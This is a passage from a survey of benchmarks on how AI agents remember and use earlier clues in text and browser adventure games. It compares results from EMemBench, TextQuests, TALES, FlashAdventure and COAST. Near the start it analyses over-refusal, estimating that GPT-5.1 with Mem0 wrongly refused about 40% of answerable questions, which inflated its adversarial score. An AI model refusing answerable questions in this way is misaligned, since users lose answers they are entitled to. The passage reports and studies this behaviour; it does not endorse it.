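The overall scores allow a rough estimate of how common such refusals are. Besides accuracy, *EMemBench* reports an F1 score,

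F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the average score on the questions that the system tried to answer and R is the average score on the questions that had an answer. A wrong refusal lowers R but not P. For GPT-5.1 with Mem0, F1 is 33.7%. R comes to about 27% if each question type counts in proportion to its number of templates, which makes P about 44%. P and R divide the same total of points by different numbers of questions, so R/P, about 0.6, is the number of questions tried divided by the number that had answers. The system must have refused something like 40% of the questions that it should have answered. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 with its history gives a ratio slightly above 1, so it hardly ever refused.

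Much of Mem0's 92.1% therefore comes from a general tendency to refuse to answer. This tendency also affects how much A-MEM appears to help the open models. On the six answerable question types, weighted the same way, A-MEM adds about 5 points to Qwen2.5-32B and 4 to Qwen3-32B, compared with 10.6 and 7.0 when the adversarial questions are included.

An agent needs to know what it hasn't seen, or it may try to fetch a sword that doesn't exist. In a puzzle, though, wrongly denying that it has seen an object is probably the worse mistake, because an agent that concludes it has never seen a key will search new rooms instead of going back to the drain where it saw one.

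### The same history for every system

In the main test of *EMemBench*, each system plays its own episode and answers questions about it, so a memory system may score higher simply because its episode was easier to remember. *EMemBench* therefore has a second setting, in which GPT-4.1 plays each text game once and every system answers the same questions about the log of that game.

The full history did better in this setting than in the main one, while LangMem and A-MEM did worse. *EMemBench* attributes this to the memory systems being designed to store and organise experience as it comes in, whereas a finished log suits a model that can read all of it. That may be right. The result also suggests that A-MEM and the full history would not tie, as they do in the table, if both had to answer about the same episode.

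When the questions covered only the first 50 steps, GPT-5.1's score from its history barely changed, going from 49.7% to 49.3%. Episode length mattered more for Mem0, which averaged 44.4% in episodes that ended early and 29.2% in those that ran the full 200 steps.

### Pictures, and people

In Crafter, the agent gets an image at each step and a line of text with its health and supplies. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% from its history and 42.1% with A-MEM, the only one of the three memory systems that could take in images. Two open models gained between one and three points from A-MEM. Scores were low on spatial questions, where the best result by any system was 24.3%. When asked what kind of ground the player had been standing on at step 113, the model answered sand, but the player had been standing on grass next to sand.

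The human study had 11 participants, who each played a text game for about 40 minutes and then took the quiz twice. From memory alone, they got 23.2% right and left about half the questions unanswered. With the log open and a limit of 60 seconds per question, they got 65.6%. On a sample of five games with 180 seconds per question, they got 71.6%. Three participants also took the Crafter test and scored 15.8% from memory and 59.2% with the log.

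GPT-5.1 therefore scored well below people who had the same log and far above people who didn't. People can finish *Zork* with the kind of memory that scores 23% on this quiz, so a high score isn't necessary for solving a puzzle. They forget what they did at step 120 but remember a grating they couldn't open. None of the quiz's templates directly tests memory for unsolved obstacles like that, so a high score may not help much either.

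(GPT-5.1 was several versions old by late 2026. Newer models would presumably do better, at least when they can read the history.)

### Doing and knowing

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures both how well agents play a game and what they know about it. Its method, Task-to-Quiz, uses small text adventures generated by a program called TextWorld. The agent first carries out a series of tasks, such as fetching an apple. The program chooses the tasks one at a time, always adding the one that covers the most new rooms and objects, so that together they cover everything the agent can reach. It also locks 40% of the doors or containers and scatters useless keys.

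The agent is then quizzed on where things are, which rooms connect, in which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether something is open, closed or locked. To mark the answers fairly, the program checks the log for what the agent could have known. For example, the agent can know that the apple is in a chest in the kitchen only if it has visited the kitchen and opened the chest. Otherwise, the correct answer is "non-answerable".

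There are 30 games, with 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. These are the results for models that had their full history in the input:

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

The best player had the lowest quiz score, and the worst player had the highest. As games got bigger, GLM-4.6's task success also fell much more than its quiz score. It completed every task in games with 3 to 5 rooms, 85% with 6 to 10 rooms, and 43% with 16 to 20 rooms, while its quiz scores for those sizes were 58%, 50% and 51%. A-MEM cut Qwen3-32B's task success from 34.4% to 18.3% but raised its quiz score slightly, to 60.3%.

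Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn the layout of a house and still fail to carry out a long plan in it, because task success depends on how long and constrained the solution is. This seems right, but the quiz score is an awkward measure of what an agent has learned. An agent that fails early sees less of the game, so "non-answerable" is the correct answer to more of its questions. On questions about connections and directions, models often scored by giving that answer. Qwen3-32B may have come first partly because it had seen little of the game and answered accordingly.

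The same problem complicates the paper's other main conclusion, that too little exploration holds agents back more than poor retrieval does. That conclusion is based on models doing worst on questions about the state of objects, where they scored 28% to 44%. An agent can learn that a box is locked only by trying to open it, and agents intent on a task don't try boxes they don't need. But the marking already allows for this by treating questions about boxes the agent never touched as "non-answerable". Models did badly on those questions too, apparently because they answered as if they knew the state of boxes they had never tried, which is a different fault from not exploring. Both faults would hurt in a puzzle, because an agent that assumes a box is locked has no reason to test it.

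### How much of the log does a question need?

An agent can answer a question about the key in the drain from one observation, but to answer "Which of the doors you found are still locked?" it needs every mention of every door. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *AgentLongBench*.

In the game, the player has to identify a hidden Pokémon. After each wrong guess, the player learns which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. The player can also call a search tool that lists the remaining candidates. A simulated player that follows fixed rules produces the histories, which run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The model under test only reads them, so it is tested on another player's log.

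Each history comes in a concise version, where the tool returns only the candidates that meet every condition, and a verbose version, where it returns a full list for each condition. At the same total length, the concise version has hundreds of short rounds, while the verbose version has fewer, longer ones. The questions are about either the game's feedback, such as how many attributes a guess got right, or the tool's lists, such as whether an item appeared in two given rounds.

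Fang and colleagues then calculated how many tokens a model must process to find and assemble the evidence for a question, which they call the adequate context length. The table compares this length with GPT-4.1's accuracy on histories of 128,000 tokens.

| Version and subject of the question | Tokens needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose, game feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise, game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
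| Concise, tool lists | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose, tool lists | 11,440 | 25.3% |

The total length is the same in every row, but accuracy falls as more of the tokens are needed to answer. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only four averages, which cover different kinds of question. It fits the results from the text games, where GPT-5.1 was good at single facts and poor at counts. If it also holds for puzzles, an agent should find it easier to recall a single clue from a long history than a complete list of unsolved problems. That is another reason for an agent to keep its own record of obstacles.

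Length still matters. Grok-4.1 stayed above 50% with histories of 2 million tokens, but GPT-4.1 fell below 30% at 1 million.

Familiar names also made a large difference. With shorter histories, GPT-4.1 succeeded 30% to 40% of the time on a task that requires combining the candidate lists to identify the hidden item. When the program replaced the Pokémon and their attributes with codes like "Item_84", nearly every model's success rate fell to almost zero, although the logic was identical. Some of what looked like remembering the episode was probably knowledge of Pokémon from training.

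Memory systems did not help here either. At most lengths, Qwen3-30B did better on its own than with Mem0, A-MEM, MemoryOS or an ordinary search. Each search returned five records, which can't be enough when every past guess rules something out. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for handwritten questions about agents' logs from games, web browsing, programming and other work. Many memory systems scored below a model that read the log itself. The best model there, GPT-5.2, scored 72.3%.

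### What the question gives away

In all of these quizzes, as in NoLiMa, the question points the agent to the fact it needs, whereas in a puzzle the agent has to realise unprompted that something it saw earlier matters.

Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *DolphinBench*, use the phrase "know to remember" for the missing ability. All three work for Mem0, which sells a memory system. Their test gives the agent office-assistant tasks instead of questions. In one, the user is out early and wants a small latte. Months before, the user had mentioned in passing that they like a particular coffee shop when they are out early. The request doesn't mention a preference, and the assistant passes only if it orders from that shop. The best combination of model and memory system completed 70.7% of 600 such tasks.

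Even so, "out early" is a hint. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) removed such hints and compared prompted recall of a fact with unprompted use of it. In their main example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, which is general knowledge that neither message includes, just as nothing in the game's text connects the magnet to the key.

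They built 125 such pairs and tested six memory systems, all with GPT-5-mini as the model. For each pair they asked directly for the fact ("What am I allergic to?") and also made the indirect request. A-MEM, with the stronger of two embedding models, gave these results:

| Measure | A-MEM |
|---|---|
| Recalls the fact when asked for it | 100.0% |
| Retrieves the fact for the indirect request | 12.0% |
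| Takes the fact into account in its answer | 9.6% |

No memory system took the fact into account more than 14.4% of the time, but GPT-5-mini used it in 84.0% of cases when Li and colleagues put it directly into the input. The allergy was in the store, and the model had learned that macarons contain almond flour, but the search never brought the two together. One system could plan and run up to fifteen rounds of searching, yet it took the fact into account only 7.2% of the time, because more searching doesn't help much when every query starts from macarons.

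Li and colleagues made the test deliberately hard. Of 1,000 candidate pairs they generated, they discarded 700 in which the fact and the request were so similar that an ordinary search might have connected them. Clues in real games vary more. Some share a word, such as a brass key and a door with a brass lock, and a search should connect those. The figures apply to clues like the magnet and the key, where the connection depends on knowing how the world works.

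Keeping the facts in the input recovered most of the loss. Li and colleagues had a model maintain a file of at most 200 lines about the user, which the harness included every time. With that file, GPT-5-mini took the fact into account in 68.8% of cases. As with compaction, though, the file has to leave things out as the history grows.

Having the fact in view isn't always enough either. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) tests whether characters in long dialogues act on what they remember. In 36 of 100 failed replies its researchers inspected, the relevant memory had not reached the model, so failed retrieval doesn't explain all the failures. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a very simple memory system matched published ones on three standard recall tests, and the systems differed clearly only when the agent had to act. The simple system retrieved the rules it needed but failed to apply them.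 Presenting the same rules more clearly closed most of the gap.

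## How well do agents use clues found much earlier in a game?

Playing a whole game tests every step of the chain at once, without a quiz question to show the agent which clue it needs. Without help, agents in 2025 finished at most two of 34 games in one benchmark and none of 25 in another. By late 2026, the strongest model was collecting two thirds of the points in a set of 54 text adventures written for people, although it already knew some of the walkthroughs from training.

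### How long do players hold on to a clue?

*FlashAdventure* measures the observation-behaviour gap in people. The researchers randomly picked four clues necessary to the story from each of seven of its browser games. Three people had played each game while software logged every click and key press, each counted as one step. For each clue, the researchers counted the steps between a player first seeing it and acting on it, then averaged the three players' counts.

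| Game | Type | Shortest gap | Longest gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery* | Detective | 95 | 655 | 409 |
| *Dakota Winchester's Adventures* | Detective | 114 | 322 | 219 |
| *Grim Tales: The Bride* | Hidden object | 57 | 92 | 71 |
| *Grim Tales: The Legacy* | Hidden object | 58 | 122 | 89 |
| *Computer Office Escape* | Escape room | 47 | 1,001 | 438 |
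| *Camping Room Escape* | Escape room | 57 | 632 | 287 |
| *Space Museum Escape* | Escape room | 157 | 303 | 246 |

The mean of the seven averages is 251.1 steps, with a standard deviation of 142.1. A few very long gaps pull the mean up, and half of the 28 clues had gaps under about 154 steps. The mean rises to about 320 without the two *Grim Tales* games, where the player only has to spot objects in a cluttered picture.

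In the tea shop game, one player picked up a duster at step 43 and gave it to a woman at step 464, which revealed new suspects. Such gaps were short in real time for people, who played at about 44 steps a minute. The average gap of 251 steps took them less than six minutes.

The agents had more trouble using early clues because their harness explicitly gave them only the latest 10 steps. Some systems added summaries or a searchable store. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether their agents had any other memory.

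The measurement probably overstates how much a player must remember. The count starts at the first sighting even if the player sees the clue again later, and objects the player has picked up stay visible in the inventory bar.

### Thirty-four browser games

The full benchmark has 15 escape rooms, 11 detective games, four dating games, two hidden-object games and two simulations. Agents get up to 1,000 steps per game.

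Three of the researchers reviewed a walkthrough of each game and agreed on milestones that no player can skip. The six milestones in the tea shop game are finding each of the five suspects and then accusing the right one. In the dating games and simulations, the measure is the game's own running score, such as affection points, as a share of the highest possible score.

A second agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, marks the player's progress. It takes over the game where the player stopped and looks for evidence of each milestone, for example by opening the detective's notebook and counting the suspects. It agreed with human markers in 282 of 300 cases.

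Thirteen people provided the human results, with three of them playing each game for the first time. These are the results for people and for most of the agents:

| Player | Games finished | Milestones reached |
|---|---|---|
| People, no step limit | 97.1% | 100% |
| People, first 1,000 steps | 51.0% | 79.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer-use version | 0% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 5.9% | 15.4% |
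| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Cradle harness | 0% | 10.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model | 0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o in the Cradle harness | 0% | 4.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Agent S2 harness | 0% | 1.2% |

The 51.0% is the fair comparison for the agents because people needed 1,142 steps on average to finish a game. Each agent played each game only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

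OpenAI's 5.9% is two games, and both are hidden-object games in which success means finding 12 things in the opening scene. These games demand the least memory of any in the set. (COAST, an agent that the same researchers built around a memory for clues, finished the same two and reached 19.9% of milestones.)

The detective games and escape rooms are the ones in which players have to remember clues and use them later. Averaged over those 26 games, the OpenAI agent and the computer-use version of Claude each reached about 9% of the milestones, compared with 81% for people within 1,000 steps. In 17 of the 26, neither agent reached any milestone. The scores are therefore limited evidence of how well agents use clues from much earlier in a game, because the agents may seldom have got far enough to need one.

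### Was it memory or eyesight?

*FlashAdventure* sorts the agents' errors into four categories.

Weak planning is the one category that involves memory. Agents returned to the same places and repeated the same actions, and the researchers attributed this to a combination of poor planning and limited memory. They also report that agents often failed to form a sensible subtask even when they had the relevant clue, so this category includes both problems keeping and retrieving clues and problems choosing a goal.

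Poor visual perception means failing to make sense of unusual screens. It can also look like forgetting, because an agent that never made out the key in the drain cannot recall it later.

Deficient lateral thinking means failing to connect things or look beyond the obvious goal. In the researchers' example, an agent in an escape room keeps circling the exit door and misses the clues nearby. Inefficient resource management appeared only in the dating games and simulations, where the player must use a limited number of turns well.

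The researchers applied these labels by hand to five games. In both the detective game and the escape room, Claude 3.7 showed weak planning, perception and lateral thinking. The researchers did not measure how many missed milestones each fault caused, so their results don't show how much of the 60-point difference from people was due to memory. Perception can't have been the only problem, because Claude completed every milestone of the tea shop game once they gave it subtasks as hints.

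All the agents in the table use models from early 2025 or before. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar games. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. Those games are visually much simpler than a Flash detective story, but current models would very likely do far better on *FlashAdventure* than those in the table.

### Infocom's games, with and without the hint booklets

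*TextQuests* uses only text, so the model doesn't have to interpret images. Phan and colleagues keep the full game history in the input, so every earlier clue remains available to the model. It has no notes or other tools.

Like players in the 1980s, the agent gets the text of the printed material that came in the box, which some puzzles require, and can return the game to any earlier step. Being able to go back raised progress by more than 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It also makes the history harder to read, because undone events stay in it and the agent has to work out which events still count.

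Progress is the largest share of a game's necessary checkpoints that the agent has completed at any point. Phan and colleagues preferred this measure to the games' own points, which the games often award for exploration the story doesn't require.

Each model played once without hints and once with InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, in its input. Here is a selection of the results after 500 steps:

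| Model | Progress without hints | Progress with hints | Games finished with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 71.2% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 of 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Grok 3 mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 0 of 25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 of 25 |

No model finished any game without hints.

The booklets give hints rather than walkthroughs. For the dam in *Zork I*, they explain that the player needs the wrench to turn the bolt and must activate the control panel first. For *Wishbringer*, they advise keeping the umbrella, which the player needs to wish for rain. These hints connect an object to a problem, as in the case of the magnet and the key.

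GPT-5 got almost twice as far with the booklets as without them, although it had the same number of steps and the same view of its own history in both runs. With the booklets, it could evidently find objects, carry them around and return to the right place across much longer stretches of a game. This is evidence that forgetting was not the main thing holding GPT-5 back; much of what it lacked was knowing what to do.

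But a booklet also serves as a memory aid. It describes the obstacles and stays in the input throughout, so it could remind a model of a dam it had forgotten or show it that a wrench it had ignored mattered. If a hint told the agent in the storeroom that a magnet can lift the key, that one line would replace the record, the link and most of the goal selection. The 33-point difference therefore can't be divided between memory and reasoning. A cleaner experiment would add only a list of the obstacles that the agent had already met, without solutions. If that helped nearly as much as the booklet, the main problem would probably be memory.

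The hints also help some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini scored within a point of each other without the hint booklets, but 28 points apart with them. A hint that states the connection helps little if the model can't pick it out at the right time or carry it out.

More time made little difference. After 800 steps, GPT-5 had reached 41.2% without hints and 75.1% with them.

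When histories grew past 100,000 tokens, models made mistakes about their own past. Besides the misplaced matchbook and the cliff they couldn't climb down, Phan and colleagues saw models walk in loops and believe they had picked up an item when they hadn't. Models also became more likely to repeat actions from their history instead of making new plans. That is particularly harmful in a puzzle, where a long history is mostly failed attempts. Phan and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened, so we can't tell how much it reduced the models' progress.

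### Generated games and games written for people

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 122 text games using the same simple harness. The model is instructed to finish the game with the highest score, receives the observations and commands so far as input, and gets 100 steps. Sixty-eight of the games come from four synthetic sets made for training software agents, and the other 54 are the human-written games in Jericho.

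The current version of *TALES* includes models released well after the first one. This table compares GPT-5, from 2025, with Claude Opus 5, from 2026:

| Set | Games | Length of a solution | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld (cooking) | 10 | about 14 steps | 100% | 100% |
| TextWorldExpress (assorted short tasks) | 16 | about 33 steps | 75.5% | 96.8% |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 12 | about 6 steps | 93.3% | 100% |
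| ScienceWorld (school science) | 30 | about 42 steps | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| Jericho (written for people) | 54 | 17 to over 500 steps | 17.2% | 22.2% |

Part of the drop in the last row comes from the step limit, since even a walkthrough earns only 58.2% of Jericho's points in 100 steps. But the best models analysed also didn't reliably finish the seven games that can be completed within 50 steps. The human-written games also differ much more from one another. *9:05* follows an office worker's morning, while *Anchorhead* is a horror story, so what an agent learns about the rules of one game may not help it in the next.

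The synthetic games are a weak test of recall over long gaps, because an agent that plays well never has to remember a clue for more than 14 steps in a game with a 14-step solution. The 100-step limit makes the long Jericho games a weak test too. In *Zork I*, a player who follows the walkthrough has 29% of the points at step 100, 77% at step 300 and all of them by step 400. An agent that stops at step 100 never reaches most of the places where its early discoveries would be useful.

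Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps to test whether the step limit was holding them back. The best gained up to 16.4 points on Jericho, but many had already stalled. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a score of 40 in *Zork I* by step 71, then spent its last 30 actions revisiting places and retrying things that hadn't worked.

*TALES* also includes a simple test of memory. In one version of its Simon Says game, the agent receives a list of actions at the start and must perform them in order, and any mistake restarts the game. Across models, the average score on all the Simon Says games correlates at 0.79 with the overall *TALES* score, so Simon Says is an easy way to screen out weak models. The correlation isn't good evidence that memory explains the other scores, since stronger models tend to be better at everything.

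### Which mistakes can a program detect?

Reading tens of thousands of logs by hand is impractical, so Cui and colleagues wrote programs that look for two kinds of failure.

The first is a failure to learn the game's rules. The program flags an agent that repeats a rejected command exactly or gets stuck in a word-for-word loop. It doesn't flag an agent for trying a slightly different wording, because trying "take lamp" after "get lantern" fails is reasonable.

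The second is a loss of awareness of the current situation. The program replays the agent's commands in the game, where it can read the true location of every object, and looks for commands that refer to something out of reach. It sorts these into three types:

| Type | What the agent refers to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Something that doesn't exist in the game and that its text has never mentioned | A ladder that the agent made up |
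| Stale reference | Something the game mentioned earlier that no longer exists | A loaf that the agent has already eaten |
| Scope violation | Something in a room that the agent has left | A magnet that is still on its shelf |

Stale references and scope violations can be treated as memory errors in which the agent remembers an object but is wrong about what has happened to it or where it is.

The top ten models averaged between 4.4 and 9.5 detected failures per game, while the median across all 76 configurations was 32. The ranking of models by failures closely matches their ranking by score (rank correlation 0.87).

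Cui and colleagues did not try to detect bad strategy, because trying things at random in a new place looks the same as sensible exploration, and telling them apart depends on what the agent already knows. Their count therefore misses the failure that matters most for old clues. If the agent sees the magnet, doesn't think of the key and walks on, every command it types is valid, and the program records no failure. A low failure count shows that an agent keeps track of its surroundings, but not that it uses what it found two hundred steps ago.

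### Zork with the solution in hand

*Can language models save us from the drudgery of playing video games?* describes an informal test that removes almost all the puzzle-solving from *Zork I*. A programmer gave models the manual and a guide to beating the game, plus a map if they could read images. A human player got the same material. The players didn't have to work out what any object was for. They only had to follow a long plan and keep track of the state of the game.

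The person scored the full 350 points in 360 actions. OpenAI's o3-pro, added in August 2025, scored 222 in 348 actions. Weaker models often failed because of something small they had done much earlier. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the guide closely but could not climb a chimney that the route required, because it was carrying a leaflet it had picked up at the start. When the programmer told it to drop the leaflet, it reached 98 points. GPT-4o-mini dropped its lantern just before going through a one-way trapdoor and waited below for the rest of the episode.

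The programmer's general impression was that most models could not recover after running into a problem. Each model played only once, and the harness discarded its reasoning after every step, leaving it with only a record of its actions.

In April 2026, the programmer added GPT-5.4-pro and reported that it almost finished the game. It had died earlier in the run, so it lost 10 points and could no longer get the map needed at the end. However, the article's table gives this run a score of 15, which doesn't fit that description, so the result is hard to use.

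### The scores in late 2026

The newest results in *TALES* show the clearest sign of change. Cui and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the 54 Jericho games, with 500 steps per run.

| Player | Score at 100 steps | Score at 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0% | 57.0% |

Without a hint booklet, Astra reached the maximum score at least once in 25 of the 54 games, which would have been remarkable a year earlier. These results are the best indication of how 2026 models would do on *TextQuests*, because the set includes 17 of the 25 *TextQuests* games and both benchmarks keep the full history. The scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 37.8% on *TextQuests*, which counts checkpoints and lets the agent return to earlier states.

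Astra also showed no sign of stalling as its history grew. Between steps 100 and 500, it gained 42 points while the walkthrough gained 38.

In the first 100 steps of a Jericho game, Astra averaged 7.1 of the errors that the programs detect, while the ten models that lead the overall ranking averaged 7.7 to 11.6. This difference is small compared with Astra's improvement in long games, so avoiding these errors doesn't explain that improvement.

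Some of the progress comes from recalling the games. On the first step of *Zork I*, the summary of Astra's reasoning included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". A model that remembers a walkthrough doesn't need to connect the magnet to the key, because the connection was in its training data. It still has to keep track of how far it has got and what it is carrying, and earlier models failed at this even when given a guide. Cui and colleagues think the main difference is that Astra can recover. Earlier models would start on a remembered sequence and fall into loops after the first death or surprise, whereas Astra finds its place again and continues to the end.

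In 29 games, none of Astra's five runs reached the maximum score. These games account for 76% of its shortfall. In 21 of them, a walkthrough reaches the maximum score within 500 steps.

A game with no published solution is a better test of whether an agent can use its own discoveries. *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game* describes one that its writer built from scratch in April 2026 to try out new models. It has 10 rooms, and the player must collect three keys to open the final door. In the hardest puzzle, the crank that turns a rotating room is missing its handle, which the player must find in one room and carry to another. The writer's harness first solved the game in August 2026, using Claude Opus 5. This is a single success in a small game, which has far fewer places to lose track of a clue than *Zork*, but the model could not have learned the route from an old walkthrough.

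## How can an agent connect a clue to the problem it solves?

An agent that has kept every observation still has to work out which object goes with which obstacle. With 12 objects and 8 obstacles, there are 96 object-obstacle pairs. If each attempt takes ten steps, mostly walking, trying them all takes 960 steps, nearly all of a 1,000-step episode. The number grows much faster in games where the player can combine objects. Twelve objects form 66 two-object combinations, and using each of those on each obstacle adds 528 possibilities, for a total of 624.

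Considering a pair takes much less work than trying it. A model can read both lists at once and dismiss most of the pairs. For example, it can rule out using a magnet on a combination lock without walking to the attic to try it. But when there are many pairs, even a fairly accurate model will approve a lot of useless ones. Suppose each obstacle has one solution and the model wrongly approves 5% of the useless pairs. It would then propose about 4 wrong pairs out of the 96, and about 31 out of the 624. The agent needs a way to pick the few pairs worth trying, and it must have both halves of a pair in its context when it chooses.

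### COAST: seek, map, solve

COAST, the agent that the *FlashAdventure* researchers built in 2025, makes this comparison a separate phase of play. It repeats three phases until it runs out of steps:

1. **Seek.** For a fixed number of steps, the agent explores without trying to solve anything. It writes down each clue it sees, with a description, a location, a type (such as item, note or code) and a guess at how the clue might be useful. It also records what it did and what the place looked like.
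2. **Map.** The model reads the clues and the record of events, and looks for past situations in which a clue would have helped. It returns at most K matches, each with an action to try. K is 5 in the published prompt. The harness removes any subtask that the agent has already solved, and if none remain, the agent goes back to seeking.
3. **Solve.** The agent works on each subtask for a fixed number of steps. If it succeeds, the harness adds the subtask to a list of solved ones. Success requires a real change in the game, such as a new item or a newly opened area.

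Suppose each seeking phase in the magnet example lasts 50 steps. The agent finds the locked door at step 5 and sees the key at step 20, so the model could already match the two in the first mapping phase and propose fetching the key to open the door. The agent then spends its solving steps at the grating and fails. Because the harness removes only solved subtasks, the model may propose this one again in later rounds, although it can read about the failure in the record of events.

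When the agent finds the magnet at step 240, it records that the magnet is on the storeroom shelf and might attract metal. In the next mapping phase, the model reads about both the magnet and the grating, and can propose lowering the magnet into the drain. If that works, the agent has the key and can match it to the door in the following round.

In COAST, the model reads the entire clue store, so it can connect the key and the magnet without a similarity search. The store averaged about 150 clues of 85 tokens each, or roughly 12,800 tokens, which fits easily in a context window. COAST can still miss the link. If the agent wrote "object in drain" while seeking, nothing in that clue suggests a magnet. COAST also prompts the model to leave out uncertain matches, and five more obvious matches could displace the right one.

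### What does the mapping phase add?

The researchers ran COAST with parts removed on five games, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table shows the share of milestones reached in the first three games and the normalised score in the last two, along with results for the same model without COAST.

| Game | Seek only | Seek and solve | All three phases | Claude without COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sherlock Holmes 2* (detective) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
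| *Grim Tales: The Bride* (hidden object) | 66.7% | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| *Camping Room Escape* (escape room) | 22.2% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| *Idol Days Sim Date* (dating) | 2.3% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 69.8% |
| *Sort the Court* (simulation) | 83.2% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 57.9% | 65.6% | 59.8% |

Adding the mapping phase raised the mean from 57.9% to 65.6%. Nearly all of that gain came from two more milestones in the detective game and one more in the escape room, with a single run of each game. The mapping phase also cut the hidden-object game from 790 steps to 225.

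COAST's lead over plain Claude was only about six points because it did badly in the dating game, where players rarely have to remember a clue for long. In three repeated runs, COAST averaged 4.3 of the 8 milestones in the detective game, compared with 3 for plain Claude, and 3.7 of the 9 in the escape room, compared with 2.3. COAST's advantage in games with a long gap between finding a clue and using it therefore looks real, but it is only slightly more than one milestone per game.

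The researchers also merged COAST's three prompts into one and gave it to plain Claude. Claude's mean fell to 46.6%, and it reached no additional milestones in the detective game or the escape room. Instructions to look for connections evidently weren't enough, and COAST's gains probably came from its separate phases and store of clues.

In the benchmark's 26 detective games and escape rooms, COAST reached an average of 13% of the milestones, compared with 9% for plain Claude. COAST reached no milestones in 17 of the games, where its memory for clues was little help because it couldn't get started.

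The model was also from early 2025, and newer ones are much better at operating games with a mouse. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra completed 91.7% of the objectives in six board puzzles that it played by clicking and dragging. Everything that matters in those puzzles is visible on the board, so they don't test linking clues to problems. It is still unclear whether a separate mapping phase would help a model that strong.

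### What happens when the agent is told what to do?

Another experiment in *FlashAdventure* gave plain Claude subtasks taken from a walkthrough. In *Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery*, the harness supplied a hint whenever the agent went 100 steps without reaching a milestone. The agent reached all six milestones in 758 turns with hints, but only one in 1,000 turns without them.

Several of the hints supply links that a player might struggle to guess. They tell the agent to give a newspaper to a bird, put sugar in a hole, and cut a chain with a crab. Claude could carry out these actions across a whole game, so its earlier difficulty was knowing what to do. COAST, which had to find the links itself, reached three milestones in this game, but OpenAI's agent also reached three without COAST's clue memory.

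The result doesn't measure only how well the agent connects clues, because the hints also tell it where to go and whom to talk to. An agent that had never visited Main Street would benefit from a hint to go there, even if it was excellent at connecting things it had already seen. A more precise test would give hints only about pairs of things the agent had already seen.

In *Computer Office Escape*, the harness gave Claude hints every 50 turns, but Claude still didn't reach the first milestone. One hint told it to look at the pattern of the books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer. The hint connected the clue to the puzzle, but Claude still had to read the pattern correctly and reproduce it. Connecting clues therefore can't have been the only obstacle in this escape room, though it may have been a major one in the detective game. The experiment included only one game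 of each kind, so it can't show which case is more typical.

### EscapeAgent: a task list and a guess for each new tool

EscapeAgent, an earlier design from December 2024, makes the comparison as soon as it finds something. Qian and colleagues built it for *EscapeBench*. It checks each new tool against a list of open tasks, and each new task against the tools it has collected.

*EscapeBench* has 12 escape-room scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the descriptions may hint at how to use an object. At the hardest, they only describe its properties, and the game gives no feedback on failed attempts. The agent can move, click on things, use a tool on an item, type in a code or combine two tools. If it makes no progress for 50 actions, the harness gives it a hint, so every game eventually ends. The main measures are how many hints and actions the agent needs.

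EscapeAgent adds a task list and a component that proposes ways to use tools. If the model proposes using the magnet on the drain, for example, the agent stops exploring and tries that. If the agent sees the magnet but leaves it on the shelf, it never compares the magnet with the tasks on its list.

The basic version of the agent has neither part and remembers only its last 10 actions. These are averages over all 36 settings:

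| Player | Hints | Actions | Progress before first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic agent | 10.3 | 724 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o, EscapeAgent | 5.0 | 453 | 47.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, basic agent | 14.5 | 982 | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, EscapeAgent | 7.9 | 645 | 31.4% |
| Yi-1.5-34B, basic agent | 24.0 | 1,573 | 12.0% |
| Yi-1.5-34B, EscapeAgent | 22.6 | 1,468 | 12.0% |
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 59.7% |

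With GPT-4o, EscapeAgent needed about half as many hints as the basic agent. That was close to the number people needed, though it still took far more actions than they did. The weaker Yi model gained very little. Prompting a model to consider uses for a tool helps only if the model can think of good ones.

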